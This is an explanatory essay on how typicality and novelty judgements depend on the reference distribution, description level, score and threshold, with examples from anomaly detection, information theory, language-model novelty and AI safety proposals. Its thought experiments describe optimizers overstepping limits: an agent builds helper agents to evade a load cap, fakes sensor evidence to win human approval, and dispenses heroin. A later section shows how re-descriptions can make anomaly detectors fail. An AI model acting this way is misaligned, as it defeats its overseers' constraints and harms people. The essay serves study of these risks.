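# Atypical relative to what: choosing the reference distribution for novelty

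## What a judgement of typicality consists of

An outcome is typical when it resembles what usually happens. To apply this test, we first have to define "what usually happens". It can mean the sentences people have written, the things people have done, the conditions the world has been in, or some more abstract pattern running through all of these. Engineers routinely make such judgements to catch card fraud or failing machinery, and call this anomaly detection. Several AI safety proposals use them more ambitiously, to make a powerful optimizer (a system that searches a huge range of options for the one that scores best on some goal) less dangerous by confining it to typical outcomes. Whether that could work, and what drawbacks it would have, depends heavily on what the outcomes have to be typical of.

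*SyntheMol-RL* (Swanson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes synthecin, an antibiotic designed by an AI program. It stopped the growth of MRSA, a drug-resistant staphylococcus, in infected wounds in mice. No earlier text mentioned synthecin, because the word did not exist. The chemistry was ordinary, since the program joined building blocks that a supplier keeps for sale, using a list of 13 common reactions. Wounds in which bacteria are not multiplying are also common, in mice and in people. The molecule has no close match among known antibiotics, though chemists had already reported relatives of it that kill insects and mites. The same result can therefore be typical or atypical, depending on which aspect of it is compared and with what.

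The verdict moves because every such judgement contains four choices:

- The reference distribution is the collection of past or possible cases, with their frequencies, that serves as the standard of comparison.
- The level of description is the set of features that represent the outcome before the comparison, such as words, actions, physical states or concepts.
- The typicality score is a number saying how well the outcome, under that description, fits the reference distribution.
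- The threshold is the score beyond which the outcome counts as atypical.

Swanson and colleagues had to make all four explicit because they needed a filter for novelty. Their reference was the antibiotics in their training data and in ChEMBL, a public database of bioactive compounds. They described molecules by chemical structure. Their score was Tversky similarity, which here measures roughly how much of a known antibiotic's structure reappears in the new molecule, and they dropped any candidate that scored above 0.6 against any known antibiotic. They synthesized and tested 79 surviving candidates, of which 13 were potent. They then searched the literature by hand and found that six of the 13 overlapped with the salicylanilides, a class of compounds with known antibacterial activity. The six now looked less novel because the chemists had widened the reference and probably changed the description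 too, from a count of shared structure to a chemist's judgement of which part of a molecule matters.

The textbook definition of an anomaly has the same parts. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from a space X of possible observations and a "law of normal behavior" with probability density p⁺. The anomalies are then the set

A = {x ∈ X : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}

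Here X fixes the description, p⁺ supplies both the reference and the score, and τ is the threshold. Changing the law from the Amazon's to Antarctica's makes a mean daily temperature below freezing normal rather than anomalous. Changing the description can change which animal stands out in a set of photographs of cats and one dog. The dog is the odd one out by species, but pixel by pixel a white cat can be closer to the dog than to the other cats.

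### Atypical, improbable, surprising, harmful

How atypical an outcome looks depends on more than its probability. A lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has exactly the same probability as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, but only the first looks odd. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, take this example from the theorist Günther Palm, who explains that people respond to a description of the draw ("the first six numbers") and that very few draws have so simple a description. Each frame of television static is also extremely improbable, yet it looks like all the others. The definition of Ruff and colleagues works for static because it requires the anomalies taken together to have a small probability. If every frame has the same density, no value of τ can single out a few of them.

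Surprise depends on an observer's expectations, so even something familiar can be surprising. Barto and colleagues give the example of a driver who finds a car door locked after thinking it was unlocked. But not everything unexpected is surprising. People don't predict the exact number of specks of dust on a desk, but they aren't surprised by it. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman conclude that a fact is surprising to someone to the extent that it is both unexpected and significant to that person. A result can also be atypical without surprising its observers. Chemists who have spent months planning a synthesis, for example, expect the molecule they get. A system that avoided what would surprise its operators would therefore follow a different rule from one that avoided what was rare in the record.

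Typicality also doesn't directly measure harm. For example, Ruff and colleagues mention cancer patients who survive for a very long time, a good outcome that is anomalous in the data, while deaths from influenza are typical every winter. Anyone who uses typicality as a safety device is betting that a powerful optimizer's unfamiliar options are dangerous more often than its familiar ones.

### Edge instantiation

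The reason for that bet is edge instantiation, an optimizer's tendency to satisfy a goal with an extreme case that the goal's designers did not intend. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the standard example. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that a sufficiently capable system would fill all the space within its reach with molecular smiley faces, since more faces fit when each one is smaller.

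The trouble here comes partly from vague wording and partly from maximization. A system that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might pick something odd, but it would not consistently favor the tiniest ones, as a maximizer would. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values. If one of those is something people care about, the solution may be very bad.

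Patching an agent's goal tends to move the extreme somewhere else. Suppose an agent with orders to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. If its owners forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents to carry the rest. If they rewrite the goal so that four buckets satisfy it completely, it keeps refilling the cauldron to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These are thought experiments, and Arbital presents the resistance to patches as a hypothesis, but they explain the appeal of a rule that keeps the system near the middle of the familiar cases instead of ruling out extremes one at a time. Quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution, apply this idea to behaviour, and Yudkowsky applied it to concepts.

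### Conservative concepts

A conservative concept is a simple rule that covers the known positive examples and as few other things as possible. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a number game in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | Numbers it admits beyond the examples |
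|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | none |

A learner that selected only for simplicity would settle on "all odd numbers". That rule is the counterpart of the molecular smiley face, because it admits 9^999, which is odd but in most other respects nothing like 13. The bare list at the bottom of the table admits no mistakes, but it also admits nothing new and is not simple. Yudkowsky wants one of the rules in between. The negative answers give little help in finding it, since all three are even and so don't exclude 9^999. The upper limit of 19 comes entirely from the positive examples. The two middle rules differ in how they treat 9 and 15, which the examples leave open. A learner that has the word "prime" can state the narrower rule briefly,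 while a learner without it has to write "odd, except 9 and 15". What counts as simple, and therefore where the boundary falls, depends on the level of description.

The burrito problem applies the game to physical objects. A system sees five burritos and five other objects, and has to make a sixth burrito that is real and safe to eat. If none of the counterexamples contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups does not exclude it. If the designers add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the counterexamples, the system may still learn nothing about ricin, and if they add ricin, it may learn nothing about radioactive iodine-131. Yudkowsky hopes that nobody will have to complete this list. The designers show the system positive examples that happen to be harmless, and a tight enough boundary around those examples excludes poisons that no one thought of.

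The boundary can also be too tight. Taylor imagines a system that has studied detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers. With a perfectly minimal concept, it might report that it cannot make any screwdriver because it cannot copy one of the 10,000 to the precision of the scan. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, accepts some errors of this kind, since a conservative system that refuses good sandwiches makes a less risky mistake than one that approves a toxic sandwich. Nobody in this exchange had a formula for the right tightness. Taylor left open whether concepts that are neither the simplest nor the smallest make up a natural kind.

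Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment on Arbital that the problem needed special machinery. A system could keep many hypotheses about what "burrito" means and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky objected that if the examples contrast fresh burritos with stale ones, such a system might still push freshness far beyond anything it had seen. In a later comment Christiano argued that if some process can judge burritos, a system rewarded by that process will discover the concept "definitely a burrito" by itself, because making definite burritos earns reward. That seems right where such a judge exists, and the two disagreed mainly about how powerful the judge would have to be. Conservative concepts matter most where the designers have examples but no judge they can trust.

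### Causes and plans

Yudkowsky extends the idea in two directions, and both are choices of reference distribution. Two burritos can produce identical images although only one is poisonous, so a boundary around past images would admit both. He therefore wants the boundary to enclose the causes of the sensory data, as the system models them, rather than the data themselves. Taylor describes a similar deception, in which a printed picture of a sandwich sits in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight lies on the scale, and a person has fallen for the trick and pressed the approval button. This is a typical lunch relative to past sensor readings, but a bizarre one relative to what past lunches consisted of. Moving from readings to causes changes both the reference distribution and the level of description. Nobody observes the causes directly, so the comparison can be no better than the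 system's model of the world.

Conservative planning applies the typicality test to how a thing is made as well as to the thing itself. A conservative plan for a burrito involves buying ingredients at a shop and cooking them, rather than assembling an indistinguishable burrito with nanomachinery. The reference distribution is the ways burritos have usually come about, or the steps of plans that people have already approved. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent in a game world can fly but carries a box across the floor, because the human players it watched stayed on the ground. If a plan needs an unusual step, a person might review that step. Familiar methods can still be bad. By Yudkowsky's account, a conservative planner trying to make humans smile might hand out existing drugs like heroin and refrain only from inventing new ones.

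Philosophers of probability call this freedom of choice the reference-class problem. John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties, and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, in which the same event can have different frequencies. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one chance of reaching eighty as a fifty-year-old, another as a smoker and another as a runner. Hans Reichenbach, who identified probability with long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice is useful to an insurer, but the narrowest class of all contains one person and has no useful statistics. *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (Alan Hájek, 2007) argues that versions of the problem also afflict the main rivals of the frequency theory, and that conditional probability, the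 probability of one thing given another, is the fundamental notion. On that view, a question about how probable something is must specify what the probability is conditional on, and a question about how typical something is must do the same.

In a safety rule, a wrong completion can do harm either by forbidding valuable new results, if the reference is too narrow, or by allowing dangerous ones, if it is too loose. A rule that allowed only molecules close to known antibiotics would have excluded synthecin, which is valuable partly because it is distant from them. A rule based only on the laboratory steps would have allowed synthecin along with everything else the same 13 reactions can produce, which Swanson and colleagues count as about 30 billion molecules. The team used a separate prediction of toxicity to choose which candidates to order. An optimizer would search for the highest score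 among everything the rule allowed, and Yudkowsky concedes that even a simple and conservative concept might include some dangerous instances for the optimizer to find.

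## How the description of an outcome changes its score

The simplest typicality score is the probability density that Ruff and colleagues use to define an anomaly, which makes the most likely outcome the most typical one. This fails even for a series of coin tosses, and the standard fix still depends on how someone describes the outcome.

### Density and the typical set

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and someone tosses it 100 times. Heads is the more likely result of every toss, so the most likely sequence is 100 heads, with probability 0.9^100, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails has probability 0.9^90 × 0.1^10, or about 8 in 10^15, roughly 3.5 billion times less likely. Yet anyone who knew the coin would find 100 heads odd and 90 heads unremarkable, because only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 17 trillion have 90, with a combined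 probability of about 13%.

Information theorists capture the unremarkable sequences with the typical set, the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average for the distribution. That average, with its sign reversed, is the entropy. For a single toss it is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

which comes to 0.469 bits for this coin. A sequence of n independent tosses x₁, …, xₙ belongs to the typical set if

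|−(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance that somebody has to choose. With 90 heads, the first term equals the entropy exactly. With 100 heads it is only 0.152. Turning one head into a tail adds 3.17 bits to the total over all tosses, so a tolerance of 0.16 admits every sequence with 85 to 95 heads. Those make up about one in four trillion of the possible sequences, but the coin produces one of them about 94% of the time. With more tosses and the same tolerance, this probability approaches 1.

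Continuous quantities behave the same way when there are many of them. In a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over d independent features, each with standard deviation σ, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about σ√d away from it. A point at distance r from the center is typical if ½|d − r²/σ²| ≤ ε, and the center itself fails this test badly when d is large. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centered on a uniformly gray image, which has the highest density but looks nothing like the samples. They proposed testing whether an input is in the typical set, instead of whether its density is high, because image models had been assigning higher densities to some unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones.

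The typical set is also partly arbitrary. Its defenders treat any outcome outside it as suspect because the set is small and nearly always contains the outcome. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reply that the same is true of other sets. For example, replacing one of the 90-heads sequences in the typical set with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. By the defenders' argument, the removed sequence is now the anomaly. The typical set differs from such alternatives in that its members are all about equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason to want that property when looking for anomalies.

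I think the oddness of 100 heads has a simpler source.

People count heads and ignore the order. If an outcome is described only by its number of heads, 90 heads has a probability of 13% and 100 heads has a probability of 0.003%, so low probability alone singles out 100 heads. The typical set uses the same description, because the probability of a sequence from this coin depends only on how many heads it contains. It therefore includes every sequence with 90 heads, even 90 heads followed by 10 tails, which would make most people suspect a trick.

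### The same cube in different units

With continuous quantities, the choice of which quantity to measure can change how typical an outcome appears. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose side lengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 meter. Measured by side length, every cube has density 1, so none is less typical than another. Measured by volume, the distribution is far from uniform. Half of the cubes have sides shorter than half a meter, so half of the probability lies below one-eighth of a cubic meter, in the lowest eighth of the range.

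The change-of-variables formula gives the new density. If a function f turns the old description x into a new one, f(x), then

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads outcomes apart and rises where f pushes them together. For example, suppose the side s of a cube has density 1. The volume s³ has derivative 3s², so the density of the volume is 1/(3s²). The natural logarithm of the side has derivative 1/s, so the density of the logarithm is s. With several features, the Jacobian determinant of f replaces f′(x), and its absolute value is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks a small volume around x.

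| Description of the cube | Density at side 0.1 | Density at side 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 | 1 |
| Volume | 33.3 | 0.41 |
| Logarithm of side | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An inspector who scored the cubes by the density of their volumes would find the large ones least typical. Another who recorded logarithms, as is routine for quantities that span several orders of magnitude, would find the small ones least typical. They would disagree even though both know the factory perfectly. Using the typical set instead doesn't remove the dependence on what is measured. An inspector who measured sides would find every cube perfectly typical, while one who measured volumes would find a cube with a side of about 0.37 meters most typical, and other cubes typical only to the extent that their sides are close to that length.

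### Any ranking, from the same data

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far this problem extends. Their starting principle is that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an outcome should stay the same under any continuous and invertible re-description. They argue by analogy with classification. Whether a photograph shows a cat depends on what was in front of the camera, and encrypting the file doesn't change that. An invertible re-description loses no information, so a classifier with enough data could learn the right labels from either version. They hold that whether an event is anomalous likewise doesn't depend on how it is encoded.

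Density violates this principle, since changing the description can give everyone the same score. For example, replacing people's heights with their percentiles makes the distribution uniform, so everyone has density 1. The same happens with several features if each is replaced by its percentile among people who share the values of the earlier features. The entropy and every person's log-density are then 0, so the typicality test accepts everyone at any tolerance.

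Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 goes further. Take any distribution whose density p is positive everywhere on a convex space, and write down any continuous score s that stays above some positive number. There is then a continuous, invertible re-description under which the density of every outcome x is exactly s(x). The construction changes only the last feature, x_D, which becomes

∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

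The derivative of this integral with respect to x_D is p/s. By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. The recipe stretches the space where the score is low relative to the original density and compresses it where the score is high. The logarithm in the cube example does the same for the score s(x) = x, except that the integral must start from 1 because the score is zero at x = 0.

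A saboteur could use this to make a detector fail completely. They would pick a region of normal outcomes that holds less than half of the probability, then choose a description that gives outcomes a score of 0.1 inside the region and 1 everywhere else, smoothed at the border. Under this description, both density scoring and the typicality test reject the normal region and accept the real anomalies. The typicality test fails too because most of the probability lies outside the region, so the average log-density is closer to that of the outcomes there. A well-meaning designer could choose a description that makes the tests succeed, but only by already knowing which outcomes should score badly.

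Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't prevent this. Some machine-learning systems fix it by converting their data into features that follow a standard Gaussian. But Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 2 shows that, with two or more features, and for any two points in the interior of the space, some continuous re-description exchanges the densities of those points while leaving the distribution unchanged. An inlier can therefore become an outlier, and the outlier an inlier. To construct the re-description, Le Lan and Dinh flatten the distribution into a uniform one and draw a circle around the midpoint of the two points. They then rotate the inside of the circle, by a half-turn at the distance where the points lie and by less and less towards the rim, where nothing moves. Rotation preserves area, so the distribution stays uniform. Undoing the flattening restores the original distribution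 with the two points swapped. The construction needs at least two dimensions because points on a line cannot go around each other.

These re-descriptions are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh agree that engineers rarely tamper with their features to fool a detector. But they reply that the features engineers use result from a long series of choices made for other purposes, including how to tune camera sensors and shrink images to a standard size. Their white-pixel example needs no tampering. They generate 15,625 pixels, each with three color values, and arrange them in a square. Nearly all the pixels are almost black, with colors spread evenly over a block of color space with a volume of 1,000. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark gray, each drawn from its own block with a volume of 1.

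Anyone looking at the square sees about 16 white dots on a black background and would call the dots anomalous. But the white pixels are packed so tightly in color space that their density is about 0.001, the same as the black pixels. The one or two dark gray pixels have a density of 0.0001, so density scoring and the typicality test both pick them out, even though a viewer can hardly tell them from the background. More data would not help, because the model of the distribution is already perfect.

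### What the theorems leave standing

The probability of a fixed event stays the same however the outcomes are described. "The side is below half a meter" and "the volume is below one-eighth of a cubic meter" pick out the same cubes, so both have a probability of one half. A rule that used such probabilities would satisfy Le Lan and Dinh's principle, but someone would have to choose the events. If an inspector divides the range of sides into ten equal intervals, each has a probability of 10%. Dividing the range of volumes into ten equal intervals instead gives the lowest a probability of 46% and the highest 3.5%. A cube with a side of 0.97 meters falls in the top interval either way, but that interval is as probable as any other in the first division and the least probable in the second. In the pixel example, sorting colors into "dark" and "white" gives the intuitive verdict, because only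 one pixel in 1,000 is white.

Discrete data, such as words, have probabilities instead of densities, so the stretching constructions don't apply to them directly. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar choice remains, because someone decides which inputs count as the same. For example, treating "run" and "ran" as one word or two changes the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues describe another way to avoid this problem. If the reference distribution gives the anomalies a density of exactly zero, no re-description can raise their density above that of the familiar cases, because zero divided by any stretching factor is still zero. They find this assumption plausible for the standard image tests, since nobody would expect a collection of animals and vehicles to include a house number, however large it grew, but they concede that it is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh are skeptical, because the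 slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes every density positive, and the models in use spread some probability everywhere. The assumption seems especially unsuitable for judging novelty, since many new outcomes just haven't happened yet, and a reference that gave them zero probability would treat them as impossible.

Even when some outcomes really have zero probability, a model may fail to learn this. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million familiar outcomes, all equally likely, and 10,000 impossible ones. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the impossible outcomes gives each of them one in a million, slightly more than it now gives each familiar outcome. It therefore ranks every impossible outcome above every familiar one. Yet its average log-probability on familiar data falls by only 0.01, so it would look nearly perfect on the usual measure of quality.

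### Dividing by a background distribution

Le Lan and Dinh's preferred remedy is to score an outcome by a ratio,

p(x) / p_BG(x)

where p_BG is a background distribution, standing for everything else that might have occurred. A re-description divides the numerator and the denominator by the same stretching factor, which cancels, so the ratio is the same in all units.

In the cube example, suppose an alternative to the familiar factory makes cubes with uniformly distributed volumes. By side length s, the familiar factory has density 1 and the alternative has density 3s², so the ratio is 1/(3s²). By volume, the densities are 1/(3s²) and 1, which give the same ratio. This ratio also equals the plain density by volume in the table above, so an inspector who scores cubes by that density is in effect comparing the familiar factory with one that makes all volumes equally likely. Plain density therefore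 also has a background, which is uniform in whatever units the data use. Writing out the ratio makes this choice explicit in the denominator, where people can argue about it.

The candidates for the background model differ widely. Researchers have used the familiar data with noise added, the probabilities implied by a general-purpose image compressor, and a model of a large and varied collection of images. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses a background model for DNA. A plain probability score for DNA sequences is sensitive to GC content, the share of the letters G and C, which can be high or low for reasons unrelated to whether the sequence is familiar. The paper trains its background model on randomly altered copies of the familiar sequences, and dividing by that model's probability makes the score roughly independent of GC content. A familiar sequence then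 outscored an unfamiliar one about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The score improved because the paper guessed well which features of the data were irrelevant.

Some such guess is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test on a single outcome can beat chance against every possible source of anomalies, even with perfect knowledge of the reference distribution. Such a test scores the outcome and accepts or rejects it based on the score. If different outcomes can share a score, an adversary can change how often those outcomes occur without changing how often each score occurs. The test then flags anomalies exactly as often as it flags familiar cases.

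Suppose a machine produces each number of heads as often as the biased coin does, but always prints the heads first. Density and typical-set membership both depend only on the number of heads, so neither can distinguish the machine's printouts from real tosses. Counting the switches between heads and tails would detect this machine almost every time, but would miss some other machine. Zhang and colleagues give a geometric version, in which a source imitates a two-dimensional Gaussian by placing every point on a diagonal line, with distances from the center distributed as they are in the Gaussian.

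If the source of the anomalies is known, however, the best test is the ratio of an outcome's probability under the reference to its probability under that source. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test catches the most anomalies for any given rate of false alarms. A perfect model of the reference alone can do worse than a flawed one whose errors happen to resemble this ratio. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a trained image model as the true distribution and training a rough copy on 40,000 of its samples. With photographs of celebrities as the anomalies, the true densities ranked an image from the reference above a celebrity photograph 96% of the time, while the rough copy did so 98% of the time.

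### Scoring by the shortest description

There is one very general candidate for the background. In the 1970s the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed basing statistics on the lengths of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it receives a set S as input. If x belongs to S, a program can always find it by its position in the list, which takes about log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The randomness deficiency of x in S measures how far the shortest program beats this:

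δ(x|S) = log₂|S| − K(x|S)

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, explain that an x with a deficiency near zero has no simple property that singles it out from most of the set. According to *On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms* (2017), the share of members with a deficiency above β is less than 2^−β, so fewer than one in 1,000 has a deficiency above 10 bits.

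This explains cases like Palm's lottery draw, where equally probable outcomes don't look equally ordinary. Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, compare a patternless string of 100 bits from a table of random numbers with a string of 100 zeros. Tossing a fair coin 100 times produces each string with probability 2^−100. But a very short program prints the zeros, so their deficiency in the set of all 100-bit strings is close to 100, while the patternless string's deficiency is close to 0.

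For a distribution P instead of a set S, −log₂ P(x) replaces log₂|S|. If we ignore the few bits that a short program takes up, 100 heads from the biased coin has a deficiency of about 15. The sequence of 90 heads followed by 10 tails has a deficiency of about 47, because it is far less probable and almost as easy to describe. A patternless sequence with 90 heads scores close to 0. Randomness deficiency therefore detects the heads-first machine that the typical set missed. It must still miss some other machines, by Zhang and colleagues' theorem. For example, a test based on a single printout would miss a machine that reprinted one old patternless sequence every time.

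This score is also a ratio to a background distribution. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show that, up to a constant, it is the logarithm of m(x|P)/P(x), where m is a universal distribution that gives more probability to outcomes with shorter programs. The ratio is inverted relative to Le Lan and Dinh's, so high values mean atypical. Using the score means assuming that anomalies come from sources with simple descriptions, which is a much weaker assumption than that they come from a particular source.

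### Typical of itself

If S can be chosen freely, any object x can be made typical by choosing the set that contains only x. That set has one member, so log₂|S| is 0, and a program that receives the set as input needs almost no further information to print x. The randomness deficiency is therefore about zero for every x. Anyone who can choose the reference set after seeing the outcome can make any outcome count as typical. This is the mathematical form of Venn's class with one person in it, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat it as the worst case of overfitting.

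Kolmogorov's answer was to limit the complexity of the set. For a patternless string of 100 bits, the one-member set needs a program of about 100 bits, so a limit of, say, 40 bits rules it out but still allows the set of all 100-bit strings. For the string of 100 zeros, the one-member set is simple enough to be allowed. This seems right, since "this coin always lands the same way" is a good explanation of those tosses. A string of 50 patternless bits followed by 50 zeros has a deficiency of about 50 among all 100-bit strings and about 0 among those that end in 50 zeros, which also form a simple set.

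The structure function records the size of the smallest set available under each limit α:

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, up to small logarithmic terms, x is as typical of this smallest set as it can be of any set within the limit. Looking for a small set under a cap on complexity is very close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a conservative concept. The theory's natural stopping point is the simplest set S for which describing S and then the position of x within it takes no more bits than K(x). In the last example, this is the set of strings that end in 50 zeros. Such a set is a mathematical candidate for the in-between kind of concept Taylor asked about, though it is defined for data that someone has already encoded as a string.

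The limit on complexity has to apply to the set itself. A set can make x look typical while containing something irrelevant. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) gives the example of a set S that consists of x and an unrelated random string y. The deficiency of x in S is at most about 1 bit, but describing S means describing y as well. Kolmogorov's other measure, the optimality deficiency K(S) + log₂|S| − K(x), includes this extra description and is about 100 bits if both strings are 100 bits long. However, it is near zero for the set that contains only x, because describing that set takes no more bits than describing x, so the limit on complexity is still necessary.

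This does not give us a working detector, because no algorithm can compute K(x) in general. K(x) also depends on the programming language, up to a constant that matters little for very long strings but can outweigh any real difference between short ones. A language with a built-in command for one particular string makes that string simple, much as the word "prime" did for the rule in the number game. Finding a short program for an outcome proves that it is atypical of the set, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the outcome is typical. For example, the binary digits of π pass the usual tests for coin tosses, so someone who doesn't recognize them could miss the short program that generates them.

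## Training text as the reference

Training text is the easiest reference to study because a computer can search all of it, if the model's developers publish it. But "typical of the training text" can mean that a sentence or its parts occur in the text, that a language model trained on the text gives the sentence a high probability, or that someone in the text has already expressed the same idea. A sentence can be typical in one sense but not in another. The line "the higher the kettle, the cheaper the bubbles" may not appear in the text, and a language model would probably give it a low probability, but it states the familiar fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

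### Counting copied phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram novelty is the share of a new text's n-grams that never occur in the reference text. For example, if the reference contains the sentences "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", the new sentence "the dog sat on the mat" has a 2-gram novelty of one fifth, because "dog sat" is the only one of its five 2-grams that doesn't occur in the reference.

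| Length n | Runs in the new sentence | Runs missing from the reference | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | "dog sat" | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | "the dog sat", "dog sat on" | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | "the dog sat on", "dog sat on the" | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | both | 100% |

Every word in the sentence appears in the training text, but none of its five-word runs do. Novelty never falls as the run length n grows, because a run can appear in the training text only if every shorter run inside it does too.

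Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, applied this measure to Pythia, a family of language models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They indexed all 334 billion of the Pile's tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process) and had the largest model write 500 documents. They compared these with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. More of the model's two-token runs were new (about 8%, against 5% in the human text), but fewer of its ten-token runs were (93%, against 98%), so the model repeated longer passages more often than people did. Many of the repeated passages were boilerplate, including the opening of a software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

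The result depended on which human text served as the comparison. Although the Pile's held-out test documents were the obvious choice, a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text. Compared with the test documents, the model's writing looked more novel for runs of every length.

Matching long runs of tokens detects copying but is a poor test of originality, because nearly every run of ten tokens is new no matter who writes it. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how well n-gram novelty matches the judgement of professional writers. They recruited 26 writers to read 50 passages of New Yorker fiction and 50 passages that two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, had written from summaries of the New Yorker passages. Including a small follow-up on two commercial models, they collected 8,618 ratings of short expressions. An expression counted as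 creative if the writer found it original and it made sense both by itself and in the passage.

To score novelty, the researchers estimated each word's probability by finding the longest run of preceding words that occurs in a model's training text and counting how often the word followed it there. They combined these probabilities into a perplexity, the inverse of their geometric mean. A perplexity of 5 means the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among five equally likely options.

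An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. Yet about 91% of the ratings in the most novel quarter did not call the expression creative, partly because only about 7% of all ratings called an expression original. A quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative had below-average perplexity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which consists entirely of common phrases. GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" scored as highly novel, but readers marked it as not fitting its passage. Saakyan and colleagues found that more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context in the OLMo models' writing, but they found no such relationship in the human writing.

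### The limits of the base model

A trained language model can give a high probability to a sentence that nobody has ever written. It would do so for "the dog sat on the mat" even if the two sentences above were the only ones about mats in its training text. A sentence can therefore count as typical under the model's probabilities even when a search of the training text finds no matching string.

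This standard is at the center of a dispute about reinforcement learning. A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers often train it further by having it attempt problems, checking the answers with a program, and making the successful attempts more likely. If the resulting model can solve problems that the base model could not, its abilities would seem to go beyond what it learned from the text. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability s of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k independent attempts is

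1 − (1 − s)^k

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 0.1% chance of at least one success at k = 1 and a 63% chance at k = 1,000. Large values of k can therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt would almost always miss.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once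 in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

With enough attempts, a model might guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the trained model's solutions to two competition problems had low perplexity under the base model. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which solutions the trained model can find.

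A simple mechanism would explain such a limit. As *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) summarizes the argument, a model that never samples a correct solution never receives a reward for one, so training has nothing to reinforce.

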